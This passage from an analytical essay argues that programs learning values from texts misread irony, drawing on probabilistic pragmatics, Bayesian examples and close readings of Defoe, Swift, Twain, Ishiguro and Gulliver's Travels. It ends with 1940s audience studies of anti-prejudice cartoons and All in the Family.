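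Booth discussed a harder case, the cry "Hail, king of the Jews". The people who shouted it at Christ were echoing his followers, and meant that he was no king. Mark's gospel adds a further irony, because Mark believed the mockers had unknowingly said something true. A program that reversed the literal meaning of the cry would recover the mockers' opinion and wrongly attribute it to Mark. To interpret Mark correctly, it would have to track who was echoing whom.

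### Irony as a guess about the speaker

Readers are often unsure what an ironic text means, but Booth's steps and Grice's rule both describe a reader who reaches a conclusion, and neither includes degrees of confidence. Kao and Goodman built a mathematical model that does, a type known as a rational speech act model. Goodman and Frank's *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* presents such models as a way to formalise how people combine words with what they know about the speaker and the context. In these models, the listener imagines a speaker choosing words to inform somebody, and reasons backwards from the words to what she probably had in mind.

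In the model, a woman called Ann looks out of a window and comments on the weather. The weather, s, has five possible states, from terrible to amazing. Her feelings, A, have two dimensions. Valence is whether she feels good or bad about it, and arousal is how strongly she feels. She wants to convey one topic, q, which may be the weather itself, her valence or her arousal. The usefulness of a remark u is

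U(u | s, A, q) = log(probability that a listener who took u literally would give to the truth about q).

Ann chooses a remark with probability S(u | s, A, q), which is proportional to e^(λU), where λ controls how consistently she picks the most useful one. A listener who understands this, but does not know which topic she has in mind, works out

L(s, A | u) ∝ P(s) × P(A | s) × Σ P(q) S(u | s, A, q),

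with the sum running over the possible topics. P(s) is what the listener expected of the weather before Ann spoke, and P(A | s) is how people tend to feel about weather of that sort.

Suppose that the sun is shining and Ann says, "The weather is terrible!" If the model assumes that she can only be talking about the weather or her valence (whether her feelings are positive or negative), it interprets her literally, because in good weather she would have no reason to make a remark that misinforms a literal listener about both. The result changes if she can also be talking about her arousal, or how strong her feelings are. People feel strongly about both terrible and amazing weather, so "terrible" truthfully conveys that she has strong feelings, and the model infers from the sunshine that they are positive. A rational person might therefore say something false about the weather because it is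 informative about her feelings. The model still takes her words into account, so if she says "The weather is ok" in the same sunshine, it infers that the weather is neutral.

To test the model, Kao and Goodman showed 49 people nine photographs of weather and asked them to rate the weather and how Ann would feel about it. These ratings supplied the expectations P(s) and P(A | s). Then 59 people saw the photographs with a remark by Ann that used one of five adjectives, chosen at random, and judged what she really thought. They also rated the remark's irony from 0 to 1. "The weather is terrible" averaged 0.90 with one of the sunny pictures and 0.15 with one of bad weather. The table shows how closely four versions of the model correlated with people's interpretations, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

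| Version | Weather | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes Ann's words | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Ignores her words and uses only the context | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| Reasons about weather and valence | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Reasons about weather, valence and arousal | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.66 |

The full model did best, although its three adjustable parameters were fitted to the same data. In the second row, a listener who ignored Ann's words and looked only at the weather would have understood her far better than one who believed her. Understanding irony depended mostly on context, at least for remarks about the weather. A reader of satire can't check the situation independently of the text, so the circularity in Booth's account of unreliable narrators returns.

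Kao and Goodman acknowledged that the model does not account for echo or pretence. It can infer that Ann is enjoying the sunshine but not that she is making fun of her gloomy brother. Bergen (2019), in *Verbal Irony, Pretense, and the Common Ground*, outlined a model of the same family in which speakers do pretend, and use the pretence to communicate about what they and their listeners both take for granted. Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues, in *(RSA)²* (2025), took a simpler route that avoids modelling a speaker's motives separately for each setting. In their model a remark u in context c follows a strategy r, either literal or ironic, and the listener averages over the two to find the intended meaning m:

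L(m | c, u) = Σ L(m | c, u, r) × P(r | c, u).

*(RSA)²* defines the ironic meaning of a text as the opposite of its literal meaning, so the weakness of sign-flipping is built into its model. But the model shows that a reader can be unsure about two separate things: whether the author is being ironic, and what the text would mean if so.

### How a careful reader can get it wrong

The first of these uncertainties is enough to explain some serious misreadings, as a small calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose three people read the same article defending an outrageous policy. The article has some cues that suggest irony, such as an odd statistic and a slightly too solemn tone. These cues are 10 times more likely if the author is ironic than if the author is sincere, and the readers agree on this. They differ only in how many writers of such articles they expect to be sincere.

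Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given evidence, is easiest to apply using odds. Each reader takes the odds that the author is sincere and divides them by 10.

| Sincere authors expected beforehand | Odds of sincerity before reading | Odds after reading | Final probability of sincerity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 1 to 990 | about 0.1% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
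| 95% | 19 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 | 66% |

The third reader noticed every cue, gave each its full weight and lowered her estimate a good deal, but she still thinks the author is probably sincere. Anyone who starts out more than about 91% confident that the author is sincere will reach the same conclusion from these cues. To bring her down to the second reader's 9%, the cues would have to be 190 times more likely if the text were ironic than if it were sincere.

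She misread the article without wanting to, perhaps because she had met many people who hold the view it defends. If so, 95% was a reasonable starting estimate. Defoe's first readers were in a similar position with "The Shortest Way with the Dissenters" because they had heard real Tories say much the same. A rival explanation is motivated processing, in which people interpret a satire in whatever way suits their own side. That may also happen, but a misreading alone is not evidence of it, because an unbiased reader with different experience could make the same mistake.

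The calculation overstates how well the third reader would detect the irony, because it assumes she agrees with the others about the cues. People who hold an author's apparent view will often find less in the text that looks odd. If the outrageous policy seems reasonable to her, its outrageousness is not a cue for her, and the ratio of 10 might fall to 3. Her final probability of sincerity would then be 86%. This may partly explain what Booth noticed about irony that mocks a reader's own beliefs, without assuming that such readers are defending themselves.

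Reading values literally amounts to starting with 100% confidence that the author is sincere. The odds of sincerity are then infinite, and dividing them by 10, or by a million, makes no difference. A program could avoid this by starting with some doubt and keeping that doubt in its records. Recording a 66% chance that the author supports the policy is much less harmful than rounding it up to certainty, and later evidence about the author can still correct the estimate.

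### Poe's law

In 2005 Nathan Poe, arguing about creationism on a Christian internet forum, remarked that without a winking smiley or other blatant sign of humour, any parody of a creationist would be mistaken by someone for the real thing. Other people extended the remark to extreme opinions in general and called it Poe's law. It is an adage, not an experimental finding, but it describes the case in which cues don't help readers tell parody from sincerity. If a sincere extremist and a parodist are equally likely to write the same words, the likelihood ratio is 1 instead of 10, and the three readers stay at 1%, 50% and 95%.

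Most parodies are probably not as perfect as that, because the parodist cannot resist going slightly too far. But a short post has little room for clues, and some extremists go too far as well, so readers can also make the opposite mistake: they take a sincere post for a parody and laugh at it.

Closer reading does not help when the ratio is really 1. The reader needs evidence from outside the text, such as the author's other posts or the name of the site that published it, and may lose that evidence when somebody copies the words elsewhere. Such a text can look just like unstable irony, since in both cases readers cannot find a definite meaning in the words alone. But the parodist has a definite meaning and could explain it in one honest sentence, while an author of unstable irony could answer every question and still leave the reader without a value to write down.

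## What a literal reading gets wrong in five ironic works

Literal value extraction fails in different ways. A reader who believes Defoe's invented Tory ends up with the opposite of Defoe's opinion. One who believes the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day* ends up with a view that Ishiguro half accepts. Critics disagree about whether a literal reading of the last part of *Gulliver's Travels* is wrong at all. These differences matter because a correction that fixes one of these readings can spoil another.

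### Defoe's impersonation of a Tory

"The Shortest Way with the Dissenters" comes close to the perfect parody that Poe's law describes. Dissenters were Protestants who worshipped outside the Church of England. The law barred them from public office, but some qualified by attending an Anglican service once a year, a practice called occasional conformity. After Queen Anne came to the throne in 1702, the House of Commons passed a bill against the practice, and High Church preachers such as Henry Sacheverell warned against letting Dissenters hold power. In December 1702 Defoe, himself a Dissenter, anonymously published the 29-page pamphlet in the voice of a man who thought Sacheverell's side had been too gentle.

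Defoe's *The Shortest-Way with the Dissenters* begins with a fable. A cock who has to sleep on the floor of a stable advises the horses that everyone should stand still so that they don't tread on one another. The speaker compares the cock to the Dissenters, who in his view discovered the merits of toleration when they lost power. He blames them for the Civil War, complains that every monarch since James I has treated them too leniently, and rejects the arguments for mercy. He admits that it is cruel to kill a snake or a toad in cold blood, but argues that killing them is a charity to the neighbours because they are poisonous. He ends by calling on his readers to "crucify the Thieves".

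A literal reader of Defoe's "The Shortest Way with the Dissenters" will conclude that he wants to exterminate the Dissenters and thinks this would be kind. Defoe supported religious freedom, so this reading is about as far from his view as it could be, and very little in the pamphlet prevents it. Booth compared the pamphlet with "A Modest Proposal" and found that Defoe had left out nearly everything that helps Swift's readers recognize the irony. Governments had exterminated heretics before, so the idea was frightening but not incredible, and some of the speaker's charges against the Dissenters were partly true. Defoe also never states his own opinions, so even a reader who knows the pamphlet is ironic cannot learn from it what he wanted.

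The best clue that the pamphlet was ironic was its author's name, which was not printed on it. Some opponents of the Dissenters used it as a genuine statement of their case. Another pamphlet, from 1703, claimed that none of the satire's first readers imagined a Whig had written it, although other people came to suspect that it was satire. Nobody counted either group, so the episode shows that informed readers could take the pamphlet literally, but not that most of them did.

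When the government found out who had written it, the Earl of Nottingham, a secretary of state, issued a warrant for Defoe's arrest for seditious libel. Defoe hid until May 1703. He had intended to tell the court that leading High Churchmen had said in earnest everything he had said in jest, but others talked him into dropping this defence, confessing and asking the queen for mercy. The court fined him 200 marks, sentenced him to prison and made him stand in the pillory on the last three days of July, according to History Today's *Daniel Defoe Put in the Pillory*. He stayed in prison until November, while his business collapsed. Whatever its legal merit, the defence he dropped explains why the irony failed, because readers who had heard the same views in earnest could easily think Defoe meant them too.

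The literary historian Ashley Marshall doubts that the irony failed. She thinks the pamphlet was a counterfeit that Defoe never meant readers to decode, and that he wanted to show his fellow Dissenters what their enemies intended. If so, the pamphlet is not stable irony in Booth's sense. Critics disagree about whether it was a botched satire or a forgery, but they agree about Defoe's view of persecution, which is what someone collecting values from the text needs to know.

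Reversing the speaker's opinions would work fairly well here, except on occasional conformity. The speaker jeers that men who will go to church to become mayors would go to forty churches to avoid hanging. Defoe also thought the practice hypocritical and had written a pamphlet against it in 1698, but he disagreed with the speaker about the hanging. A reader who reversed everything would wrongly conclude that Defoe defended occasional conformity.

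Defoe later published several explanations of what he had meant, but readers have to treat these with some care too. He was already being paid to write in praise of the government's policies when the pamphlet appeared, and after his release he worked as a propagandist for Robert Harley, a Tory.

### Swift's list of other expedients

Swift gave his readers much more help in *A Modest Proposal*. Even a reader who knew nothing about him could guess that he did not mean what his economist proposes. The economist begins sensibly, with the beggars in the streets of Dublin and the cost of keeping their children. He calculates that poor parents in Ireland have 120,000 surviving children a year, sets aside 20,000 for breeding, and recommends selling the other 100,000 as meat when they are a year old. Nursing a child costs two shillings and a gentleman will gladly pay ten for the carcass, so the mother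 makes a profit of eight.

A literal reading produces more than one value, because the economist also has scruples. A friend has suggested that children of 12 to 14 could replace venison, now that so many gentlemen have killed off their deer. The economist disagrees, partly because some people might think the practice "a little bordering upon cruelty", which he says has always been his strongest objection to any project. Swift also disapproved of cruelty, so a program that recorded this value would be right. The economist's fault is that he never thinks to apply it to the infants. The clearest sign of what Swift is attacking is that the economist talks about people as livestock, calling the infants' mothers "breeders" and describing a newborn as "just dropt from it's Dam".

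What Swift wanted instead appears near the end, in a paragraph where the economist refuses to hear about "other expedients". They include:

- taxing absentee landlords at five shillings in the pound, or 25%;
- using only clothes and furniture made in Ireland, and giving up foreign luxuries;
- curing the expense of pride, vanity, idleness and gambling;
- ending political factions and learning to love the country;
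- teaching landlords to show their tenants some mercy; and
- making shopkeepers honest, industrious and skilful.

Jack Lynch, who edited and annotated the text, notes that the proposals in this list are serious and that Swift advocated several of them in his other publications. Lynch also quotes a 1729 letter to the poet Alexander Pope, in which Swift complains that two-thirds of Ireland's revenues are spent abroad and that Irishwomen are too proud to wear Irish cloth. These complaints closely match the first two items. Booth observed that Swift put the list in italics for readers who still needed a hint.

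Someone who takes *A Modest Proposal* literally will wrongly conclude that Swift favoured eating infants and opposed taxing absentee landlords. Negating the proposal corrects only the first mistake. The resulting entry ("do not eat children") is correct, so it can be easy to miss that it omits Swift's support for the tax.

The paragraph after the list is harder to classify. The economist does not want to hear about these remedies until there is "at least a Glimpse of Hope" that somebody will sincerely try them, and he says he has worn himself out over many years by offering "vain, idle, visionary thoughts". Swift had been offering such thoughts himself. He seems to be recommending the remedies while despairing that anyone will try them, so the economist's dismissal of them is ironic, though the pessimism about their prospects may be Swift's own.

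Swift attacks the Irish as well as the English. He mentions a country that would be glad to eat up the whole Irish nation without salt, and he predicts that Irish shopkeepers would respond to a boycott of foreign goods by uniting to cheat their customers. A reader who records only that Swift defended Ireland against England has noticed the irony and one of its targets, but has missed that it is also aimed at the Irish readers who were most likely to buy the pamphlet.

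One joke is particularly easy to misread. The economist regrets that so many "good Protestants" have left the country to avoid paying tithes to "an idolatrous Episcopal Curate". Lynch explains that these Protestants are Dissenters, whose principles Swift, an Anglican clergyman, rejected. Swift is mocking the Dissenters, whom Defoe went to the pillory for defending, but modern readers who have learned to see Swift as a friend of the oppressed may well take the economist's sympathy at face value.

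### Huck Finn's verdict on himself

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, a boy who has run away from his violent father travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. By chapter 31, two swindlers have sold Jim for forty dollars and he is being held prisoner on a farm. Huck feels guilty. He believes that he has robbed Miss Watson, who owns Jim and never did Huck any harm, and that people go to everlasting fire for such things. He tries to pray but cannot. He then writes Miss Watson a letter saying where Jim is, and feels clean of sin for the first time in his life.

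Before sending the letter, Huck remembers that on their journey Jim used to stand Huck's watch as well as his own so that Huck could go on sleeping, and that Jim called him the best friend he had ever had. Huck says "All right, then, I'll go to hell", and tears up the letter.

If we take Huck at his word, helping a slave escape is a sin, and he committed it because he was too badly brought up to do right. Almost all critics believe that Twain admired Huck's decision and was attacking the religion and law that made a kind boy ashamed of it. Twain supported this reading in his notes for an 1895 lecture, where he described the novel as one in which "a sound heart and a deformed conscience" collide and the conscience loses.

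Huck means every word, unlike Defoe's and Swift's speakers, who are masks for a writer who is joking. A program that searched the passage for exaggeration or a mocking tone would find neither, because Huck is a frightened boy telling the truth as he sees it. The irony is in the mismatch between his judgement and the facts he reports. Everything he remembers about Jim is a reason to help him, while the reasons against helping all come from what adults have told Huck.

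That evidence persuades only a reader who already thinks that a friend's freedom matters more than an owner's property. Twain published the novel about twenty years after the United States abolished slavery, when he could expect many readers to think so. A slaveholder in the 1840s, when the story takes place, could have accepted all of Huck's facts and still read the chapter as a sad account of a boy's damnation.

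A learner that ignored what Huck says and watched what he does would pick up fairly good values. Quixote, the program that Riedl and Harrison trained on stories, based its rewards on events, not on characters' opinions of them. If it could have followed a novel, it would have rewarded tearing up the letter and going to rescue Jim. But Riedl trusted stories because he thought protagonists act out the values of their culture, and Huck is admirable in this chapter because he acts against his culture's values.

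Agreement about chapter 31 has not settled how readers judge the whole novel. In 1885 the public library in Concord, Massachusetts, removed the book because its committee found it coarse, not because anybody thought it favoured slavery. More recent critics have objected to its constant use of a racial slur and to its last chapters, in which Tom Sawyer turns Jim's rescue into a long and humiliating game even though he knows Jim is already legally free. Some think this ending undoes the moral achievement of chapter 31. A reader can be confident that Twain thought Huck was right to help Jim, but much less confident about how far Twain's respect for Jim extended.

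### The butler's loyalty

Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day* (1989) is a harder case because its narrator, Stevens, is devoted to something that is often good. He has spent most of his life as butler to Lord Darlington, an English aristocrat who worked for reconciliation with Germany between the wars and let the Nazis use him. In 1956, after Darlington's death, Stevens looks back on his career while driving across England. He believes that a great butler has "dignity", which to him means never stepping out of his professional role, and that a butler serves humanity best by serving a great gentleman and leaving world affairs to him.

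Stevens lives by this rule. His father dies upstairs during an important conference at the house, and Stevens goes on serving the guests. He says he remembers the evening, for all its sad associations, with "a large sense of triumph". When Darlington orders two maids dismissed because they are Jewish, Stevens arranges it, although the housekeeper, Miss Kenton, tells him it is wrong.

Ishiguro reveals much of the truth through other people's remarks. While Stevens is serving on the night of his father's death, Darlington tells him that he looks as though he is crying. Stevens has not mentioned tears, and he blames the strain of a hard day. In Phelan's terms, this omission is underreporting. Stevens also claims to be proud of having worked for Darlington, yet he twice denies having worked for him when asked. Near the end, he tells a stranger on a pier that Darlington at least made his own mistakes,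 whereas he himself only trusted Darlington, and he asks what dignity there is in that.

A literal reader who stopped halfway through *The Remains of the Day* would record that a good servant does not question his employer. Critics generally take Ishiguro to be asking what such loyalty is worth if the servant never finds out what it is for, and how a man harms himself by treating grief as a lapse in professional standards. Ishiguro has said in interviews that he thinks of most people as butlers, because they do a small job for somebody else and hope it contributes to something good.

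Ishiguro still values loyalty. Stevens's devotion and skill are real, and the novel would be much less sad if they were worthless. A literal reader goes wrong by recording this value without the limit Ishiguro places on it. Reversing it to "servants should be disloyal" would be just as wrong. A missing limit is also hard to notice afterwards. Someone checking a list of extracted values would question "sell infants as food" but probably accept "loyalty to one's employer is admirable".

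Judging the narrator by his actions helped with Huck but doesn't help with Stevens, because Stevens does exactly what he recommends. Reading to the end helps more, since he partly corrects himself on the pier, though readers disagree about how much he has learned. He decides to practise making jokes because his new American employer seems to expect them. Some readers see this as the start of a warmer life, and others as one more way of pleasing a master.

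### Gulliver and the rational horses

For the fourth voyage of *Gulliver's Travels*, critics have never agreed on an answer against which to mark a literal reading. Hassall, in *Discontinuities in Gulliver's Travels*, quotes a letter that Swift's friend John Gay sent him ten days after the book came out in 1726, reporting that everyone was reading it "from the Cabinet-council to the Nursery". Hassall also quotes Thackeray, who later called the fourth voyage "horrible, shameful, unmanly, blasphemous". (Some of Thackeray's own readers had thought him immoral for letting Barry Lyndon tell his story.)

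In the last part of *Gulliver's Travels*, Swift takes his narrator to a country ruled by the Houyhnhnms, horses who live by reason and have no word for lying. The Houyhnhnms share it with the Yahoos, who look human and are filthy, greedy and violent. Gulliver comes to worship the horses and to think of all humans as Yahoos, himself included. The horses eventually make him leave. Back in England he can hardly bear the smell of his wife and children, so he buys two young horses and talks to them for several hours a day.

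On the surface, then, the horses are a model of virtue. The critic James Clifford divided interpreters of the voyage into two schools. "Hard" critics think the horses represent some kind of ideal, while "soft" critics think Swift is satirising them as a false one. *The Houyhnhnms As a Moral Ideal For Humans*, an essay that describes both schools, takes the "soft" side.

Much in the book supports the soft school. Gulliver's behaviour at home is ridiculous. The Portuguese captain who rescues him is very generous to him, yet Gulliver can barely stand his company. The horses debate whether to exterminate the Yahoos, in much the same tone as Defoe's Tory. The critic Irvin Ehrenpreis argued that the horses represent the belief that people guided by reason have no need of specifically Christian virtues, a belief that Swift, as a clergyman, could hardly have approved of.

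The best-known reply came from R. S. Crane. Logic textbooks of Swift's time defined man as the rational animal and used the horse as a stock example of an irrational one. Crane thought Swift had simply swapped the two to insult human pride. If so, there is no reason to look for hidden faults in the horses. A hard critic can also admit that Gulliver ends up absurd, because a man may be driven half mad by something true. Booth found the arguments of Crane and his ally George Sherburn sound but still thought the question extremely difficult to decide. Sherburn himself doubted that critics would ever all agree, and they still don't. VoegelinView's *What Makes us Human*, an essay for the book's three-hundredth anniversary, calls the horses "altogether superior" to the Yahoos but also remarks on how cruelly the horses dominate them.

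The dispute is over how to read the irony in Gulliver's voyage to the horses, not whether Swift uses irony or whether Gulliver is generally reliable. *The brainwashing of Lemuel Gulliver* contrasts this voyage with an earlier scene in which Gulliver offers to make guns and explosives for the King of Brobdingnag. The irony in that scene is stable because a reader needs only one step to see that Swift is condemning Gulliver and the Europe he speaks for. With the horses, a reader who takes that step is still on "shifting sands", and the essay counts the irony as unstable. Booth allowed that it might instead be stable irony whose clues have been lost, since Swift may have had a definite opinion that his friends understood. The text alone cannot rule this out.

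A literal reader takes the horses' way of life to be Swift's ideal. The hard critics agree, and this reading may be right. The error would be to record it with full confidence, and a sophisticated reader could make the same error with the soft interpretation. Both schools accept that Swift was attacking human pride, so that can be recorded without qualification.

| Work | What a literal reader records | What critics attribute to the author | Main clue | Kind of error |
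|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defoe, "The Shortest Way with the Dissenters" | Exterminating Dissenters is a mercy | Support for religious freedom | The author's identity; almost nothing in the text | Full inversion |
| Swift, "A Modest Proposal" | The poor should sell their infants as food; other remedies are useless | Anger at landlords, England and Irish folly; support for the other remedies | Livestock language; the list of expedients | Inversion, or omission if the reader only negates the proposal |
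| Twain, *Huckleberry Finn*, chapter 31 | Helping a slave escape is a sin | Huck is right and his conscience is wrong | Huck's memories of Jim | Inversion of a sincere narrator's verdict |
| Ishiguro, *The Remains of the Day* | A good servant does not question his employer | Loyalty does not excuse a person from asking what it serves | Other characters' remarks; Stevens's denials | Lost limit |
| Swift, *Gulliver's Travels*, fourth voyage | Rational horses are the model of virtue | No agreement | None that settles it | False certainty |

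### Do the exceptions wash out?

Close reading can show that value inversion happens and what forms it takes, but not how often it happens. Critics write about these five works because they are ironic, so even a much longer list chosen the same way could not be used to estimate the proportion of ironic works in a library. A defender of learning values from stories could accept every row of the table and reply that the library contains far more fables than satires like "A Modest Proposal".

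Riedl made a similar reply in 2016, when Ira Flatow, the presenter of Science Friday, suggested that a computer watching television would think everything was about shooting and cops and robbers. Riedl said that learning systems pick out "the most prevalent signals", and that shows with antiheroes are "a vast minority" of what a society produces. In Vice's *If We Don’t Want AI to Be Evil, We Should Teach It to Read*, he opposed removing antihero stories, because whoever chose the stories would be claiming to know better than everybody else what is right. He wanted to include everything, arguing that more examples make it easier to find the "average behavior". (The bioethicist Jonathan Moreno told Vice that some filtering was unavoidable.) Riedl was talking about antiheroes, not irony, but by the same argument sincere texts should outweigh ironic ones.

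Whether misread ironic passages affect the result depends on the norm, as two counts with invented numbers show. Suppose a program collects every passage about some practice and classes each as supporting or rejecting it. The program cannot recognize irony, so it counts an ironic endorsement as support, although the author rejects the practice.

| | Much-discussed practice | Practice defended mostly in mockery |
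|---|---|---|
| Sincere rejections | 810 | 7 |
| Sincere endorsements | 90 | 1 |
| Ironic endorsements | 100 | 12 |
| Total | 1,000 | 20 |
| Support on a literal count | 190 of 1,000, or 19% | 13 of 20, or 65% |
| True support | 90 of 1,000, or 9% | 1 of 20, or 5% |

Riedl's reply holds for the much-discussed practice. Although the literal count doubles the apparent support, which would matter for representing minority opinions accurately, the program still finds that most authors reject the practice. But for the practice defended mostly in mockery, it finds that most authors approve, when 19 out of 20 reject it.

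The algebra is simple. With R sincere rejections, E sincere endorsements and I ironic ones,

literal support − true support = I / (R + E + I),

so the error equals the ironic share of everything written about the practice. The majority flips when I is greater than R − E. That would take more than 720 ironic endorsements of the much-discussed practice, but only 7 of the other.

A larger library does not correct this error. If the program read a thousand times as many passages in the same proportions, it would find 12,000 ironic endorsements among 20,000 and would still report 65%. More examples do help when errors point in different directions, since these tend to cancel out. Literal readings of ironic endorsements, however, all push the count the same way. Ironic rejections, such as the economist's refusal to hear about a tax on absentees, push it the other way, but there is no reason to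 expect the two to balance for any particular practice.

Mockery is likely to make up much of the writing on a topic when hardly anybody argues about it seriously. Few people have published a sincere essay against selling infants as food, because nobody needs one, so Swift and his imitators may have produced a large share of the writing on the subject. The same can happen with an opinion that has lost nearly all its defenders and survives mainly as a joke.

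The invented counts understate what a capable learner could infer, because they treat each practice separately. A program that had read thousands of stories in which a child's death is a catastrophe could work out that people condemn eating children, however many satires it had taken literally. This defence is good for extreme proposals but weaker for narrow ones, such as whether a butler should ask what his employer's guests are planning. Many sincere books praise loyalty and many praise conscience, so the related evidence is mixed, and a handful of literal readings of novels like Ishiguro's could determine which one the program favours.

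Huck's case raises a different objection to counting, one that applies even when no irony is involved. Most sincere sermons, laws and newspaper articles in 1840s Missouri would probably have supported Huck's belief that helping Jim was theft. According to Vice, Riedl was aiming only for machines with values as good as people's own, so he might accept that result as a limitation of the method. But a method that discounts exceptions would discount Twain's own view along with misreadings of him.

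Someone would have to separate the ironic statements about a real topic from the sincere ones to tell which of the two counts the topic resembles. Counting was appealing because it was supposed to let the program skip that step.

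## Surveys of audiences for comedy that mocks prejudice

Booth could only guess how many readers identified Humbert with Nabokov, but American sociologists had started counting similar misreadings of simpler material in the 1940s. The American Jewish Committee wanted to reduce antisemitism and hired the cartoonist Carl Rose to draw nine cartoons about a bigot named Mr. Biggott, which went out to more than 80 newspapers in 1945. *The Bureau of Applied Social Research and Comics Studies in the 1940s* (Giner-Monfort, 2024) describes Mr. Biggott as an elderly, old-fashioned white man with a spider's web on his head.

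In one cartoon, Mr. Biggott glares at a billboard honouring local war heroes, whose names include Berkowitz and Kelly, and calls it disgraceful. In another, he lies ill in bed and tells his doctor that he will accept only sixth-generation American blood. In a third, he turns away an American Indian job applicant, Mr. Eaglefeather, because his company employs only "100 per cent Americans". Most of the people researchers interviewed about Rose's cartoons misunderstood them, although their meaning looks obvious.

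### What readers made of Mr. Biggott

Interviewers from Columbia University's Bureau of Applied Social Research showed three of the cartoons to 160 white, non-Jewish, working-class men in New York and questioned each for one to three hours. Kendall and Wolf (1949), in *The Analysis of Deviant Cases in Communications Research*, counted a man as understanding the message if he saw both that the cartoons were about prejudice and that they ridiculed it. Only 36% did. Another 31% saw neither point, and many of these men took the drawings for ordinary newspaper comics. The remaining 33% made a value inversion, seeing that the subject was prejudice but thinking that whoever put out the cartoons wanted to stir it up.

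Kendall and Wolf related these mistakes to whether each man was prejudiced and whether he was aware of prejudice. They called him prejudiced if anything he said showed a negative attitude to a minority, which was true of 67% of the sample. They called him aware if he repeatedly condemned behavior like Mr. Biggott's without being asked and discussed prejudice as a wider social problem.

| Group | Understood | Misunderstood | Share who understood |
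|---|---|---|---|
| Prejudiced and unaware | 21 | 68 | 24% |
| Prejudiced and aware, or unprejudiced and unaware | 28 | 31 | 47% |
| Unprejudiced and aware | 8 | 3 | 73% |

Both relationships persisted when the researchers compared men with similar schooling. But awareness is a doubtful predictor, because the researchers judged it from the same interview they used to test understanding. A man who keeps attacking Mr. Biggott has probably noticed that the cartoonist is attacking Mr. Biggott too.

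Prejudice also can't explain all the mistakes. About 53 of the men showed no prejudice, and judging by the counts, at least 15 of those still misunderstood the cartoons. The drawings caused some of the confusion. Only a few men noticed the name "Mr. Biggott", and few of those connected it with bigotry. The cobweb was meant to show that his ideas were outdated, but men took it for a veil, a flycatcher, a backscratcher or the Stars and Stripes.

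The Bureau also surveyed 692 women in Decatur, Illinois. Giner-Monfort takes the results from an unpublished report of 1946, and they look much worse. Only 5% of the women answered all four of the main questions correctly, and 32% got none right. Yet they generally disliked Mr. Biggott, and 62% compared his views to Hitler's. They evidently found it much easier to see that he was unpleasant than to say what the artist was trying to do.

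The 36% and 5% figures are not really comparable. Patricia Kendall and Marion Strauss, who compared the two studies, thought that a long conversation about the cartoons had helped the men understand them. The women had no such help with their questionnaire, and some of its questions required knowledge of American fascists of the day. A woman who understood the joke could therefore still score lower because she didn't follow politics.

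### How prejudiced readers avoided the point

*The Evasion of Propaganda* (1947), by Eunice Cooper and Marie Jahoda of the American Jewish Committee, uses some of this research and examines how prejudiced people respond to propaganda against prejudice. Johnson's master's thesis, *The Relationship of Dogmatism Scale Responses to the Detection of the Satire* (1976), reviews this literature and lists the four kinds of evasion they found. People avoided identifying with the character they were meant to see themselves in, treated the message as invalid, put it into a different frame of reference, or did not understand it.

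Kendall and Wolf traced one of these escapes step by step. A prejudiced man would first identify with Mr. Biggott, and often he briefly saw the point. One such man, asked what the artist was trying to do, answered, "Trying to make a chump out of me maybe." This was uncomfortable, so he looked for some way in which Mr. Biggott was unlike him. He might dwell on Mr. Biggott's ugliness or stupidity, expose him as a social climber, or decide that he was really a foreigner or a Jew. He could then have safely admitted that Mr. Biggott's opinions were ridiculous, but Kendall and Wolf thought he was by then so busy separating himself from Mr. Biggott that he had lost track of what the cartoon was about, which they called "derailment".

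If the researchers were right, these men did not misunderstand only because they expected the cartoonist to be sincere, since that would not explain why a man grasped the point and then lost it. This brief understanding is the best evidence in these interviews for motivated processing. But the researchers inferred it from what people said in conversation, and they already knew which men had ended up misunderstanding.

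Kendall and Wolf also had to explain why 21 prejudiced and unaware men did understand. They suggested that some of these men felt no shame about their prejudices and so had nothing to escape from. A third of the 21 seemed secure in their attitudes during the interview, compared with 18% of the 68 who misunderstood. That is about 7 men against 12, so the difference could be chance. Others understood for more specific reasons. An openly antisemitic man of Irish descent sympathised with Mr. Biggott until he found the name Kelly on the list of disgraceful heroes. Several young men saw their own fathers in Mr. Biggott and were delighted to see him made a fool of.

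One of the three exceptions in the other direction was a man who talked warmly about his Jewish friends but thought the cartoons were meant to insult Jews. The researchers suspected that he was hiding some antisemitism, partly because he had praised a Jewish doctor as "a white man", but they called this inconclusive. Their caution was necessary, because no one could refute their theory if everyone who contradicted it could be said to have hidden prejudice.

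### Understanding a satire without agreeing with it

The interviews also show that missing a joke is different from siding with its butt. One of the prejudiced men understood the cartoons and remarked, "maybe I'm a bigot". He then agreed with Mr. Biggott about jobs, saying that employers should take on foreigners only when every native American had work. The man with the Jewish friends condemned prejudice but misunderstood the cartoons, concluding that "some crackpot" had drawn them to spread it.

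The first man is a better guide than the second to what the cartoonist valued, because he understood the cartoonist's opinion even though he disagreed with it. Researchers cannot distinguish these men from readers who missed the satire by asking only whether people like or agree with a satirised character, and most of the later research relied heavily on such questions.

### Archie Bunker's admirers

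After the interviews, the Bureau advised the American Jewish Committee to make the satire easier to recognise and to add a character who behaved better than Mr. Biggott. The television comedy *All in the Family*, which CBS began broadcasting in January 1971, had such a character in Mike, who argues constantly with his bigoted father-in-law, Archie Bunker, from the left. Von Hodenberg says these arguments subjected Archie's attitudes to "constant ridicule". An announcer introduced the first episode by explaining that the program hoped to show how absurd prejudices are. This was a warning in the author's own voice, the most direct of Booth's five kinds of clue.

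Critics doubted that the satire would work. The novelist Laura Hobson objected that Archie was lovable, which she said a bigot could not be. The producer, Norman Lear, thought that laughing at Archie would encourage Americans to face their own prejudices. CBS telephoned viewers in the first weeks and found that most enjoyed the show and were not offended. The network implied that these viewers must be noticing the satire, but viewers who agreed with Archie could have enjoyed the show too.

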